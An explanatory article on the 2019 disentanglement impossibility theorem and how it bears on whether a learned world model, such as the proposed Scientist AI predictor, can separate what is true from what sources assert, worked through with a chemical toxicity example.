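# Can a learned world model separate what is true from what was said? The 2019 disentanglement impossibility theorem and its consequences

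## What does it mean for a model to keep truth and assertion apart?

A model that keeps truth and assertion apart can give separate answers about whether a claim is true and what people say about it, and those answers can differ. Separating the two is difficult for a system that learns about the world mainly by reading, because each sentence depends partly on how things are and partly on who is writing. A similar problem arises in disentangled representation learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the separate factors behind data, such as the position of an object in a photograph and the light falling on it. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and co-authors proved that, for arbitrary data, no method can recover such independent factors from observations alone. Most research in this field concerns images.

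### The basic concepts

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet should exist, and Neptune was a latent variable in their model of the solar system until they saw it through a telescope in 1846.

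A *generative model* describes how latent variables produce observations. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version, which has two steps. The model first draws the latent variables, or factors, z₁, z₂, … independently, so their joint probability is the product p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … . It then draws the observation x from p(x | z), the distribution of observations given those factors. For a photograph, the first step sets the object's pose, its location and the lighting, and the second produces the image. The function that turns factors into data is called the *mixing function*. A *world model* is the generative model broadest in scope, a learned probabilistic account of how the world produces the data, including human statements.

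Running such a model backwards, from the data to the latent variables, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each value of a latent variable given the data. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test flags 90 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. Someone who tests positive then has about an 8 percent chance of having the disease.

More data usually sharpen a posterior, but some questions stay open no matter how much data arrive. Suppose someone weighs flour in identical bowls but never weighs an empty bowl. If the readings average 800 grams, the bowl may weigh 300 grams and the flour 500 on average, or each may weigh 400. A hundred thousand more readings would not settle which. The total is *identifiable*, which means that the distribution of the data determines it, given the model's assumptions, but the split between bowl and flour is not. Theorists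 usually settle for identifiability up to some stated ambiguity, such as the order or sign of the model's factors.

In a *disentangled representation*, each true factor has its own coordinate, which changes only with that factor. Suppose a program summarizes photographs of a lamp in two numbers. If one number tracks the lamp's angle and the other tracks the room's brightness, the representation is disentangled. If the program instead stores the sum and difference of angle and brightness, anyone who knows the formula can recover the original values, but dimming the room changes both numbers, so the representation is not disentangled. Requiring a separate coordinate for each factor is a strict reading of the term. Locatello and colleagues note that the field lacks a formal definition and uses a variety of competing metrics.

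When several models fit the data equally well, the choice among them has to depend on something other than the data. After the numbers 1, 2, 4, a learner that favors doubling predicts 8, while one that favors steps that grow by one predicts 7. Such a preference is an *inductive bias*. *Supervision* is outside information about the factors themselves, such as the photographer's note of the lamp's angle beside each picture. *Weak supervision* gives less than full labels, as when the photographer records only that two pictures share the same lighting.

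### Fact, slant and assertion

Now let the data be text about chemicals. Manufacturers, laboratories, journalists and anonymous commenters write about whether particular compounds are toxic. A compound either is toxic at a given dose or it isn't, and that is the fact. Everything else about a source that shapes what it says is *slant*: a commercial stake, a cautious temperament, an outdated textbook, a wish to please the reader. Fact and slant together produce an assertion ("this compound is toxic"), and the assertion then turns up somewhere in a particular wording. As a causal diagram:

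fact → assertion ← slant

assertion → text

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, likewise observes that human writing in general represents what people chose to say about the world, and that a learner goes wrong if it treats the writing as a direct picture of the world.

A world model suited to this material would contain a *truth latent*, which represents whether or how far a claim holds, and an *assertion latent*, which represents what people say or would say about the claim. The assertion latent is unobserved in most cases because most sources never comment on most compounds. Whether toxicity is latent depends on the observer, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* builds this dependence into its definitions. The laboratory that ran the test observes the result, while a system that only reads the write-up has to infer toxicity.

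The direction of the arrows is an assumption. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend it for a very similar case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that human beliefs generally result from states of the world, so variables of the form "someone asserted x" typically lie downstream of factual ones. They add that a single fact such as "compound C has property P" can account for assertions across many contexts, each of which would otherwise need its own explanation. Their argument is informal, and they ask anyone who builds such a system to test it. Assertions can also affect the facts they describe, since enough rumors about a bank's solvency may ruin the bank. Chemistry is a cleaner example because talking about a molecule cannot make it toxic.

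An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces work together. Suppose one compound in five is toxic and there are only two kinds of source.

| Source | Says "toxic" of a toxic compound | Says "toxic" of a harmless one | Probability of toxicity after "toxic" | Probability of toxicity after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Manufacturer | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |

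The last two columns are posteriors. When a laboratory says "toxic", the toxic case has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the harmless case 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the posterior probability of toxicity is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. A manufacturer's reassurance hardly moves the estimate from its initial 20 percent. A manufacturer's admission raises it slightly more than a laboratory's alarm does, because manufacturers in this example almost never say "toxic" falsely.

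Reading of this kind treats an assertion as evidence whose weight depends on who made it. The idea predates today's language models. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) argues that any system that deals with other agents will often find that they observe things it cannot. Their beliefs, which they may reveal by communicating, can therefore give the system information it has no other way to get.

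### Why truth and assertion are not two independent factors

In the causal diagram, truth and slant together cause the assertion. Truth and assertion are therefore dependent, unlike angle and brightness, so a disentangling method cannot assign one coordinate to each. If manufacturers write nine texts in ten, for example, 27 percent of the texts about a toxic compound call it toxic, compared with about 3 percent of the texts about a harmless one. A model that forced truth and assertion to be statistically independent would misrepresent at least one of them.

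Truth and slant are the better candidates for independence, since a writer's motives need not depend on whether the compound is toxic. Even this is an idealization, because a firm with a dangerous product has more reason to deny the danger than a firm with a safe one. Causes that start out independent also become dependent once their shared effect is known, so after reading the assertion, learning the writer's slant changes the probability that the compound is toxic. Someone who reads an unsigned text calling a compound safe should put the probability of toxicity at about 16 percent. If a laboratory turns out to have written it, the figure drops to 3 percent, and if a manufacturer did, it rises to 17.

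Truth and assertion therefore remain related even in a model that keeps them apart, but the relation is asymmetric. If a laboratory replaces the manufacturer as the speaker and the compound stays the same, the assertion may flip but the truth value does not change. If a toxic compound replaces the harmless one and the speaker stays the same, the truth value changes and the assertion may well change too. The strict standard of one coordinate per factor suits truth and slant, but an assertion latent has to respond to both.

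### What goes wrong under collapse

*Collapse* occurs when the variable meant to be the truth latent instead encodes what was said. The term follows Bengio and colleagues, who want to avoid a system that "collapses into imitation of what humans say".

Of a hundred texts about a toxic compound, ninety from manufacturers and ten from laboratories, on average 27 would call it toxic (18 from manufacturers and 9 from laboratories). If the compound were harmless, about three would. A reader who knows how reliably each kind of source reports toxicity, and who can assume that the writers did not copy one another, can be almost certain that the compound is toxic. Given the same texts and asked whether the compound is toxic, a collapsed model outputs 27 percent, because that is the chance that the next text will call it toxic.

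The 27 percent figure is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of text. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that unbiased and carefully calibrated inference does not prevent deception and bias in a system that predicts only the variables it observes. They imagine the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appearing in the training data. Its presence shows little more than that somebody wrote it.

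A collapsed model's errors depend on why people say what they say. If an old handbook misprinted a safe dose and later authors copied it, the model repeats the misprint. If the person asking mentions owning shares in the manufacturer, the model gives the answer that people tend to give shareholders. If the manufacturer lied, the model repeats the false claim. The errors also depend on how often a claim appears. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. They argue that ordinary training on this text would produce a model that makes the same claim, and that every further copy would make the problem harder to fix. If the data instead attribute each such statement to its source, further copies mainly teach the model about the people who make the statement.

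Collapse is also easy to miss. When people know the answer and have no reason to hide it, what they say is true, so a collapsed model will pass a test made of such questions. It may also predict text very well. A false answer isn't always a sign of collapse, either. If the laboratory botched its assay, a sound truth latent may assign a high probability to something false, but that probability is still an estimate about the compound rather than about what someone would say.

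The reader in the example had a table of how often each source tells the truth, but a learner that starts from text does not. The figure of 27 percent fits a toxic compound described mostly by evasive manufacturers. It fits equally well a harmless compound whose writers raise false alarms a little over a quarter of the time. Whether the text, or any other available information, is enough to tell these two cases apart is a question of identifiability, and Locatello's theorem is relevant to it.

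### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in 2025, depends on whether a model can separate what is true from what was said. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June of that year, is still building it, with 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The system is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it pursues no goals in the world, and to explain what people say, whereas ordinary language models learn to imitate it. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gives 0.05. The training data record most text as *communication acts*,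 which state only that a named source said something, and reserve a separate *factual syntax* for measurements, proofs, computations and hypotheses about the world. LawZero hopes to use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm. If the Predictor failed to separate truth from assertion, it would return what people tend to say about such actions, including whatever their promoters say. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions. The accompanying argument for accuracy assumes that, with enough data and computation, a question in factual syntax will come to carry its intended meaning, which Bengio and colleagues leave for experiments to test.

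## What did the 2019 impossibility theorem prove?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that ambiguity like that of the chemical texts is very general. Whenever data come from two or more independent continuous factors, another set of factors, each a blend of all the original ones, would produce the same data with the same probabilities. A learner that sees only the data cannot tell which set is the real one.

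### The theorem

Theorem 1 concerns a list of latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) and has two conditions. There must be more than one factor (d > 1), and their joint density must be a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d), which means that the factors vary continuously and independently. Under these conditions there are infinitely many functions f that turn the old factors into new ones, f(z), such that:

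- f is one-to-one and maps the set of possible values onto itself, so anyone who knows f can get the old factors back from the new ones;
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u, so the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones and are just as independent of one another;
- ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j, so a small change in any one old factor changes all the new ones.

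Locatello and colleagues call factors related in this last way *completely entangled*. The theorem requires more than one factor, because a single factor has no other factor to mix with. It also requires the factors to have a density, so as stated it does not cover a yes/no claim, which has none.

So far this is a fact about factors, and it takes one more step to reach a conclusion about learning. Say the world draws z and then produces an observation x from p(x | z). Now imagine a rival world whose hidden factors are ẑ. It draws ẑ from the same distribution as z, applies f in reverse to get f⁻¹(ẑ), and produces x from the result exactly as the first world would. The observations have the same distribution in both:

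P(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz = ∫ p(x | ẑ) p(ẑ) dẑ

A disentangling method that receives only samples of x cannot distinguish the two worlds. If each coordinate of its representation matches one factor of the first world, each coordinate mixes all the factors of the second. The method therefore fails to disentangle the factors of at least one world.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) defines the missing property, identifiability, as the requirement that p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) implies θ = θ′, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The two worlds above don't meet this requirement because they produce the same distribution of x from different latent variables.

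### The proof

The construction of f relies on a symmetry of the normal distribution. Most distributions lack this symmetry, but any continuous factor can be converted into a normal one and back.

The proof starts by converting each factor to its percentile, gᵢ(vᵢ) = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ), which is uniform between 0 and 1. It then converts each percentile to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution, hᵢ(vᵢ) = ψ⁻¹(vᵢ), where ψ is the normal distribution function. Both conversions act on each factor separately, so the factors are not yet mixed.

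The second step mixes the variables with an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects points without stretching. This leaves the distribution unchanged because the joint density of d independent standard normal variables is proportional to exp(−½(y₁² + … + y_d²)), which depends only on the distance from the origin. For complete entanglement, A must also have no zero entries, so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.

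Locatello and colleagues obtain such a matrix from a Householder transformation, which is a reflection. They choose any α between 0 and 0.5 and form a unit vector v with v₁ = √α and every other entry equal to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). They then set A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out gives AᵀA = I, so A is orthogonal. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and its off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ. (The published appendix has −vᵢvⱼ, a slip that does not affect the argument.) No entry of A is zero, because no vᵢ equals 0 or √½. Each α gives a different matrix, so the family of functions is infinite.

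The third step undoes the first, taking each rotated coordinate back to a percentile and then to the scale of the original factor. Written as one formula,

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))

By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times the slope of the conversion for factor j, divided by the slope of the conversion for factor i. None of these three numbers is zero, so ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is not zero either, which completes the proof.

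If two factors are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, their points fill a square, and rotating the square directly would push its corners outside the permitted range. The proof therefore converts the factors to the normal scale, applies a matrix there, and converts the result back. With a matrix that takes the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, each divided by √2, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the normal scale, then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82) back on the original scale. If the second factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the first doesn't change, the result is (0.86, 0.77). Both new coordinates have changed, but over many draws the new points still fill the square evenly.

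### Toxicity and slant

Locatello and colleagues wrote about images, not toxicity and slant, but the simplest case of their proof is enough for this application. Let t be the toxicity of a compound and s the slant of whoever writes about it, positive for sources that exaggerate danger and negative for sources that play it down. Suppose t and s are independent and standard normal, so that 0 is average and a value of 2 exceeds about 98 percent of cases. The assertion, meaning how toxic the text makes the compound sound, is t + s.

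Because both factors are already normal, the first and third steps of the proof drop out and only the mixing remains. The new factors are

u = (t + s)/√2 and w = (t − s)/√2

The first variable, u, is the assertion on a different scale. The second, w, is high when a source plays down the danger of a very toxic compound. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent. The pair (u, w) therefore has the same distribution as (t, s). The Householder recipe gives this pair at α ≈ 0.146, up to the order and sign of the coordinates.

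Now compare two world models. The first draws t and s and then produces a text from p(x | t, s). That recipe can be as complicated as one likes, and the text may include details that betray the source's slant. The second model draws u and w, works out t = (u + w)/√2 and s = (u − w)/√2, and then follows the same recipe. Take a compound with t = 1.2 and a writer with s = −0.8. In the second model the same case has u ≈ 0.28 and w ≈ 1.41. The squares add up to 2.08 either way, so both models give the case the same density, about 0.056. This holds for every case that could lie behind a text, and so the two models also agree on the likelihood of the text (φ is the standard normal density):

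∫∫ p(x | t, s) φ(t) φ(s) dt ds = ∫∫ p(x | (u + w)/√2, (u − w)/√2) φ(u) φ(w) du dw

After a million texts, the ratio of the two likelihoods is still exactly 1, so someone who began by giving the models even odds would still give them even odds. Locatello and colleagues note in their 2020 commentary that the impossibility persists even with infinite data, although if that data were labeled, a method as simple as comparing each case with its nearest neighbors would converge on the right answer.

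The models give different answers when somebody reads the first coordinate as the compound's toxicity. Suppose a text is detailed enough to determine both factors. If an alarmist with s = 2 has written about a compound of average toxicity, the first model correctly returns 0, but the second returns 1.41, which would make the compound more toxic than 92 percent of all compounds. If a writer with s = −2 has understated the toxicity of a compound with t = 2, the second model returns 0, so the dangerous compound appears to have average toxicity. The second model has collapsed in the sense of the previous section, even though it predicts text as well as any model could.

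The correlation between u and t is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the assertion accounts for half of the variation in u. Checking the latent variables for independence would not expose the problem, because u and w are as independent as t and s.

Rotating by any angle θ, not just 45 degrees, gives a coordinate t cos θ + s sin θ that is standard normal, has an independent partner, and has correlation cos θ with the truth. These candidates range continuously from the truth at 0 degrees, through the assertion at 45, to pure slant at 90.

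Variational autoencoders, a common type of generative neural network, usually assume standard normal factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) calls this habit curious because it makes the ambiguity worse. Khemakhem and colleagues note that such a network can absorb the rotation into its first layer, so the rival model can have the same architecture with different weights.

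### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues prove that no disentanglement method can succeed for arbitrary generative models. They do not claim that disentanglement fails on every data set, and they say that real generative models may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. Such a bias must make the learner settle on one of the many solutions that fit the data, and that solution must match the process that produced it. A bias that suits photographs of objects might be useless or harmful for text. How well the biases of existing methods work is an empirical question, which they study by training more than 12,000 models.

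A learner may also find the right factors by luck, since the theorem rules out only a guarantee based on the data alone. It implies that the rival model fits the data equally well, but not that the rival is as simple or natural as the true one.

Contrary to another misreading, an entangled representation still contains the truth, since t = (u + w)/√2. A chemist with a few laboratory results could estimate the two weights by ordinary regression and then read toxicity off the entangled model without error. Accurate prediction of toxicity from a representation is therefore no evidence that any single coordinate stands for toxicity. The chemist needed the laboratory results to learn which combination to take, because the texts alone don't provide that information.

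The impossibility applies to a learner that has only samples of x. Knowing which texts describe the same compound, for example, would be additional information, and the equal likelihoods above don't imply that the two models would fit it equally well.

### Roots in independent component analysis

The theorem is related to older results in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices from two microphones that each pick up both. If the mixing is linear, so that each microphone records a weighted sum, the voices are identifiable up to order and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian (normally distributed). *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* contains a short proof. Points spread uniformly over a square show why. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner,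 so when one coordinate is at its extreme, the other must be near the middle. This dependence between the coordinates makes the rotation detectable. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the rotation can't be detected.

Nonlinear mixing removes this protection. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that a function applied to each source separately can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one, so checking for non-Gaussian signals no longer helps. All continuous sources can therefore be converted to the Gaussian case, which was the exception in the linear theory, and the 2019 proof begins with this conversion.

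The French statistician Georges Darmois had already found a different construction in 1952, which works for any two variables x₁ and x₂. It pairs x₁ with the percentile of x₂ among cases that share the same x₁. Pediatric growth charts use the same idea. Height depends on age, but a child's height percentile among children of the same age does not, because a tenth of the children at every age fall in the lowest tenth for that age. Age and height-for-age are therefore independent, and together they determine height. But one could also rank ages among children of the same height, which would make height and age-for-height the independent pair. Statistics on ages and heights cannot show which pair is the real one. The construction can also start from any quantity computed from the data, such as how alarming a text's wording sounds, and it will still produce a second variable independent of that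 quantity.

In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalized this by showing that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. They also gave ways to construct families of them. Hyvärinen's annotated list of his papers, *Publications*, adds that the two proposed a restriction of the model under which the solution is unique. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) treats the rotation of Gaussian factors as a well-known counterexample, tries the 45-degree case on two sources, and shows that a further assumption about the mixing function can distinguish a large class of such false solutions from the true one.

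*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* calls the 2019 paper's construction "a slight variation" on Darmois, and Locatello and colleagues themselves say that readers from the ICA field may not find the result surprising. Locatello (2021) lists the differences in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, the dissertation that grew partly out of this work. The classical result does not specifically show that the rival factors are entangled with the originals, and Darmois's procedure leaves the first variable essentially unchanged. The newer theorem mixes every factor into every other. It also allows the observation to depend on the factors with some noise and to lie in a different space from them. These last two points are technical for images but matter for text, because the same fact and slant can be worded in countless ways, and a paragraph is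 a different kind of object from a pair of numbers representing fact and slant.

### Factors that are not independent

Treating toxicity and slant as independent is an idealization, and if they are dependent, the theorem's condition of a factorized density is not met. Locatello and colleagues say in a footnote that the theorem applies only to factorized priors (a *prior* here is the distribution of the latent factors before any data), but that they expect a similar result for others. The footnote is unchanged in the longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

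Khemakhem and colleagues give an argument that closes most of the gap, using the theorem of Hyvärinen and Pajunen. For factors z with any distribution, there is a transformation g that turns them into independent standard normal variables. It works through the factors in order, keeping the first up to a change of scale and removing from each later one whatever depends on those before it. Once the factors are independent and normal, any orthogonal matrix M can rotate them, and reversing g restores the original distribution:

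z′ = g⁻¹(M g(z))

The new factors z′ have the same distribution as z, correlations included, and in general mix the old ones.

Suppose, for instance, that t and s are still standard normal but have a correlation of −0.5. The part of s that t does not explain, rescaled to variance 1, is e = (s + 0.5t)/√0.75, which is independent of t. Rotating t and e by the same matrix as before and then reversing the first transformation gives

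t′ ≈ 1.12t + 0.82s and s′ ≈ −0.30t − 1.12s

Both have variance 1, and their correlation is again −0.5. The false truth latent t′ still rises when the source exaggerates, and its correlation with real toxicity is again 0.71. Giving the learner the exact correlation between toxicity and slant would therefore not help it distinguish t from t′.

The argument is slightly weaker than Theorem 1 in one respect, because Khemakhem and colleagues do not prove that every new factor depends on every old one. They also assume an *unconditional* prior, meaning the distribution of the factors does not depend on anything else the learner can observe. Their main results cover what becomes possible when the distribution does depend on something the learner can observe.

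## Why do unsupervised methods sometimes succeed anyway?

The 2019 theorem rules out a guarantee that unsupervised methods will succeed, but they can still do well on particular data. Several had scored well on images before the theorem was published. Locatello and colleagues tested how dependable those scores were. They trained six methods on seven data sets, at six settings each, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Training the resulting 12,600 models took about two and a half years of processor time.

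### The 2019 experiment

All six methods were variational autoencoders with ten latent variables. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each variable, then draws a random value from each resulting distribution. The decoder rebuilds the image from those values. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard normal prior.

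The methods differ in how they modify the penalty. β-VAE multiplies it by a constant, and AnnealedVAE loosens it gradually so that the network can encode one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty for statistical dependence among the latent variables. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the overall distribution of these variables toward independence. The six settings were different strengths of these modifications.

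Locatello and colleagues knew the true factors behind every image, so they could measure disentanglement, and they used six scores. One is the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For each true factor, it compares the two latent variables that carry the most information about that factor, and divides the difference in information by the factor's entropy. The average over factors is 1 for perfect disentanglement and near 0 when the factors are thoroughly mixed.

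On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a run with a lucky seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good setting.

Settings tuned on labeled data can be carried over to unlabeled data, but their advantage shrinks when the data set changes. Locatello and colleagues picked the best setting for one seed, data set and score, then compared it under a new seed with a randomly chosen model. When the data set and score stayed the same, the selected setting won or tied in 80.7 percent of 10,000 trials. The figure fell to 59.3 percent when the data set changed, and to 54.9 percent, little better than chance, when the score changed too. The journal version, with over 14,000 models and an eighth data set,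 gives 81.9 percent for the easiest case and 52.7 percent for the hardest.

Even with a good setting, the result depends on the random seed, so a user without labels also needs a way to recognize a good run. Reconstruction error, the penalty, the overall training objective and the measured dependence among latent variables can all be computed without labels, but none of them consistently tracked disentanglement.

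The rotation behind the theorem explains much of this success. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that if the prior is rotationally symmetric, rotating the latent variables and adjusting the decoder to match changes neither the likelihood nor the idealized training objective. Measuring dependence doesn't help either, as we saw with the false pair u and w in the toxicity example.

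In the journal version of their paper, Locatello and colleagues suggest that a method by Duan and co-authors may at least identify stable settings. But a setting is also stable if every run encodes what was said rather than what is true.

### How variational autoencoders choose their axes

Luck alone cannot explain why these methods sometimes succeed. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) report that β-VAE reached an average MIG of 0.60 on Shapes3D, a standard set of rendered images. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no prior and adds no noise, reached 0.06. Something in the variational version must therefore break the rotational symmetry.

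Rolínek and colleagues trace the effect to a computational shortcut. The encoder outputs a separate variance for each latent variable but no correlations, so the noise it adds always lies along the axes. Let cⱼ be the direction and amount by which the decoded image changes when latent variable j changes. Noise with variance σⱼ² in each variable then adds about

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + …

to the reconstruction error. The penalty acts as a budget for precision. In simplified form it fixes the product of the variances, so the network can reduce the noise in one variable only by accepting more in another. With two variables, the best allocation leaves an error proportional to 2‖c₁‖‖c₂‖.

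Rotating the latent variables changes the lengths of c₁ and c₂ but not the area of the parallelogram they span. For a given area, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides are perpendicular. Training therefore favors axes whose effects on the image are perpendicular. For linear networks, Zietlow and colleagues prove that these axes are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. This result does not determine the order or sign of the axes. If the data vary equally along two of them, it does not determine the rotation between those two either.

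The analysis assumes that the network either uses each latent variable with little noise or ignores it. Rolínek and colleagues found that this held for at least 90 percent of training time in every case they checked. When they removed the shortcut by letting the encoder output correlations between latent variables, the disentanglement score of β-VAE on dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

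None of this work concerns truth and assertion, but the same formula applies to the toxicity example. Suppose ten numbers describe a text. Nine measure how alarming its wording is, and each equals t + s, where t is toxicity and s is slant. The tenth measures a habit of the writer, such as the use of capital letters, and equals s. Subtracting the tenth number from any of the others gives t, so the only issue is which axes the network learns.

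With toxicity and slant as the axes, the squared lengths are 9 and 10, and the noise penalty is 2√90 ≈ 19.0. With u, the rescaled assertion, and its partner w as the axes, the squared lengths are 18.5 and 0.5, and the penalty is about 6.1. The minimum penalty is 6.0, at a rotation of 46.6 degrees. The first axis then has a correlation of 0.9996 with the assertion and 0.69 with the truth, so the bias that helps with images leads almost exactly to collapse here.

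If one feature measured alarm and nine measured the writer's habits, the first axis would mostly track slant, and the second would have a correlation of 0.99 with toxicity. The network's result depends on which kind of feature is most common, regardless of accuracy.

Dittadi (2022) explains in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* that a strongly penalized network ignores factors that affect the reconstruction too little to be worth encoding. Some of his β-VAEs failed to represent a cube's rotation and instead drew a cylinder, which is roughly the cube averaged over all its rotations. In the ten-feature text with nine measures of alarm, the first axis accounts for 97 percent of the variance. A network that kept only that axis would lose the information needed to separate toxicity from slant, and no later reweighting could restore it.

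### A small change in the data

Zietlow and colleagues showed how much the success on images depends on this alignment. They trained β-VAE repeatedly and kept the most entangled and the most disentangled result. They then trained another network to make small changes to the images, so that the entangled representation became easier to decode and the disentangled one harder. The true factors stayed the same. As a control, they added unstructured noise of the same maximum size. These are the average MIG scores on Shapes3D:

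| Method | Original images | Modified images | Images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The modification hurt SlowVAE, which is surprising because SlowVAE assumes that factors change sparsely over time, and that assumption comes with a proof of identifiability. In practice, it still relied on the variance of the images. The modification did not hurt PCL, which also uses the order of the data in time but is not a variational autoencoder. A proof of identifiability therefore doesn't show that a particular training procedure reaches the right answer for the reason given in the proof.

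Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have the convenient structure of the benchmarks. Text raises a further worry because its writers determine which features are common. A campaign that floods the record with alarming or soothing prose could change the axes a model learns even if the facts about chemistry stay the same.

### Assumptions about geometry

Other researchers have looked for explicit assumptions under which unlabeled data do determine the factors. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume *local isometry*, meaning that a small step in the factors, in any direction, moves the observation by an equal distance. The condition is JᵀJ = I, where J is the mixing function's matrix of partial derivatives (its Jacobian).

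The procedure first finds each observation's nearest neighbors, applies principal component analysis within each neighborhood, and joins the local results into one map. With infinite data, this recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. Linear independent component analysis then finds the original axes, provided the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian. It can't determine the order of the factors or the scale of each one. The theorem requires isometry only in a rescaled and linearly mixed version of the true factors, not in the factors themselves.

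Horan and colleagues tested the procedure on eight sets of realistic generated images, each with two varying factors, and it succeeded on all eight. On one set, of cats that differ in pose and fur color, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. But Horan and colleagues had sampled the factors independently from uniform distributions, which guaranteed the statistical half of the assumption.

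In the toxicity example, this approach does favor truth over assertion if toxicity and slant are independent and uniform instead of normal. The same ten features are a linear function of the two factors, so a suitable linear mixture satisfies local isometry and the theorem applies. Toxicity and slant are the only independent pair among the linear combinations, and none of the others is independent of t + s. The procedure would return toxicity and slant, but it wouldn't label which is which, and it might return harmlessness in place of toxicity.

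This success requires the factors to be independent. If firms with dangerous products deny the danger more often, toxicity and slant are correlated. Independent component analysis normally returns uncorrelated coordinates, so it could not return both. Slant also has many components, so toxicity would be one unlabeled coordinate among many even if the method recovered it.

The isometry assumption is hard to justify for language. Inserting "not" reverses a claim but changes only one word, while two honest reports of the same experiment may share few words. Distances in a numerical encoding of text might match differences in meaning better, but the assumption would then have to be justified for that encoding.

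*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) drops the requirement of equal distances. It defines factors by their *orthogonal influence*, meaning that the changes they cause in the observation are perpendicular at every point. It also assumes technical conditions, including that the mixing function is invertible and that any interaction between factors already shows when the factors vary one at a time. If the factors are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine them up to order and a separate rescaling of each.

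Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which does not rule out disentanglement under restrictions of this kind. Their more ambitious result drops the assumption that the factors are independent but requires that every combination of their values can occur. They illustrate this requirement with the position of a ball on a field. Any horizontal position can occur with any vertical position, but not every distance from a fixed point can occur at every angle, because the far corners lie only at certain angles.

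Defining concepts by orthogonality wrongly favors what was said over what is true. In the ten-feature text, toxicity changes the nine measures of alarm, and slant changes the same nine plus the tenth feature. The two effects have an inner product of 9, so they are far from orthogonal. If the coordinates are the assertion and slant instead of toxicity and slant, the assertion controls the nine measures and slant controls only the tenth feature, so their effects are orthogonal.

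The requirement that factors combine freely offers only limited protection. If toxicity and slant have fixed upper and lower limits, the most alarmist writer can never make a compound sound completely safe, so assertion and slant do not combine freely. Toxicity and slant do, but they still fail the orthogonality condition, so the theorem covers neither pair. That is better than a guarantee for the wrong pair, but it does not recover the truth.

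### Clusters and sparse effects

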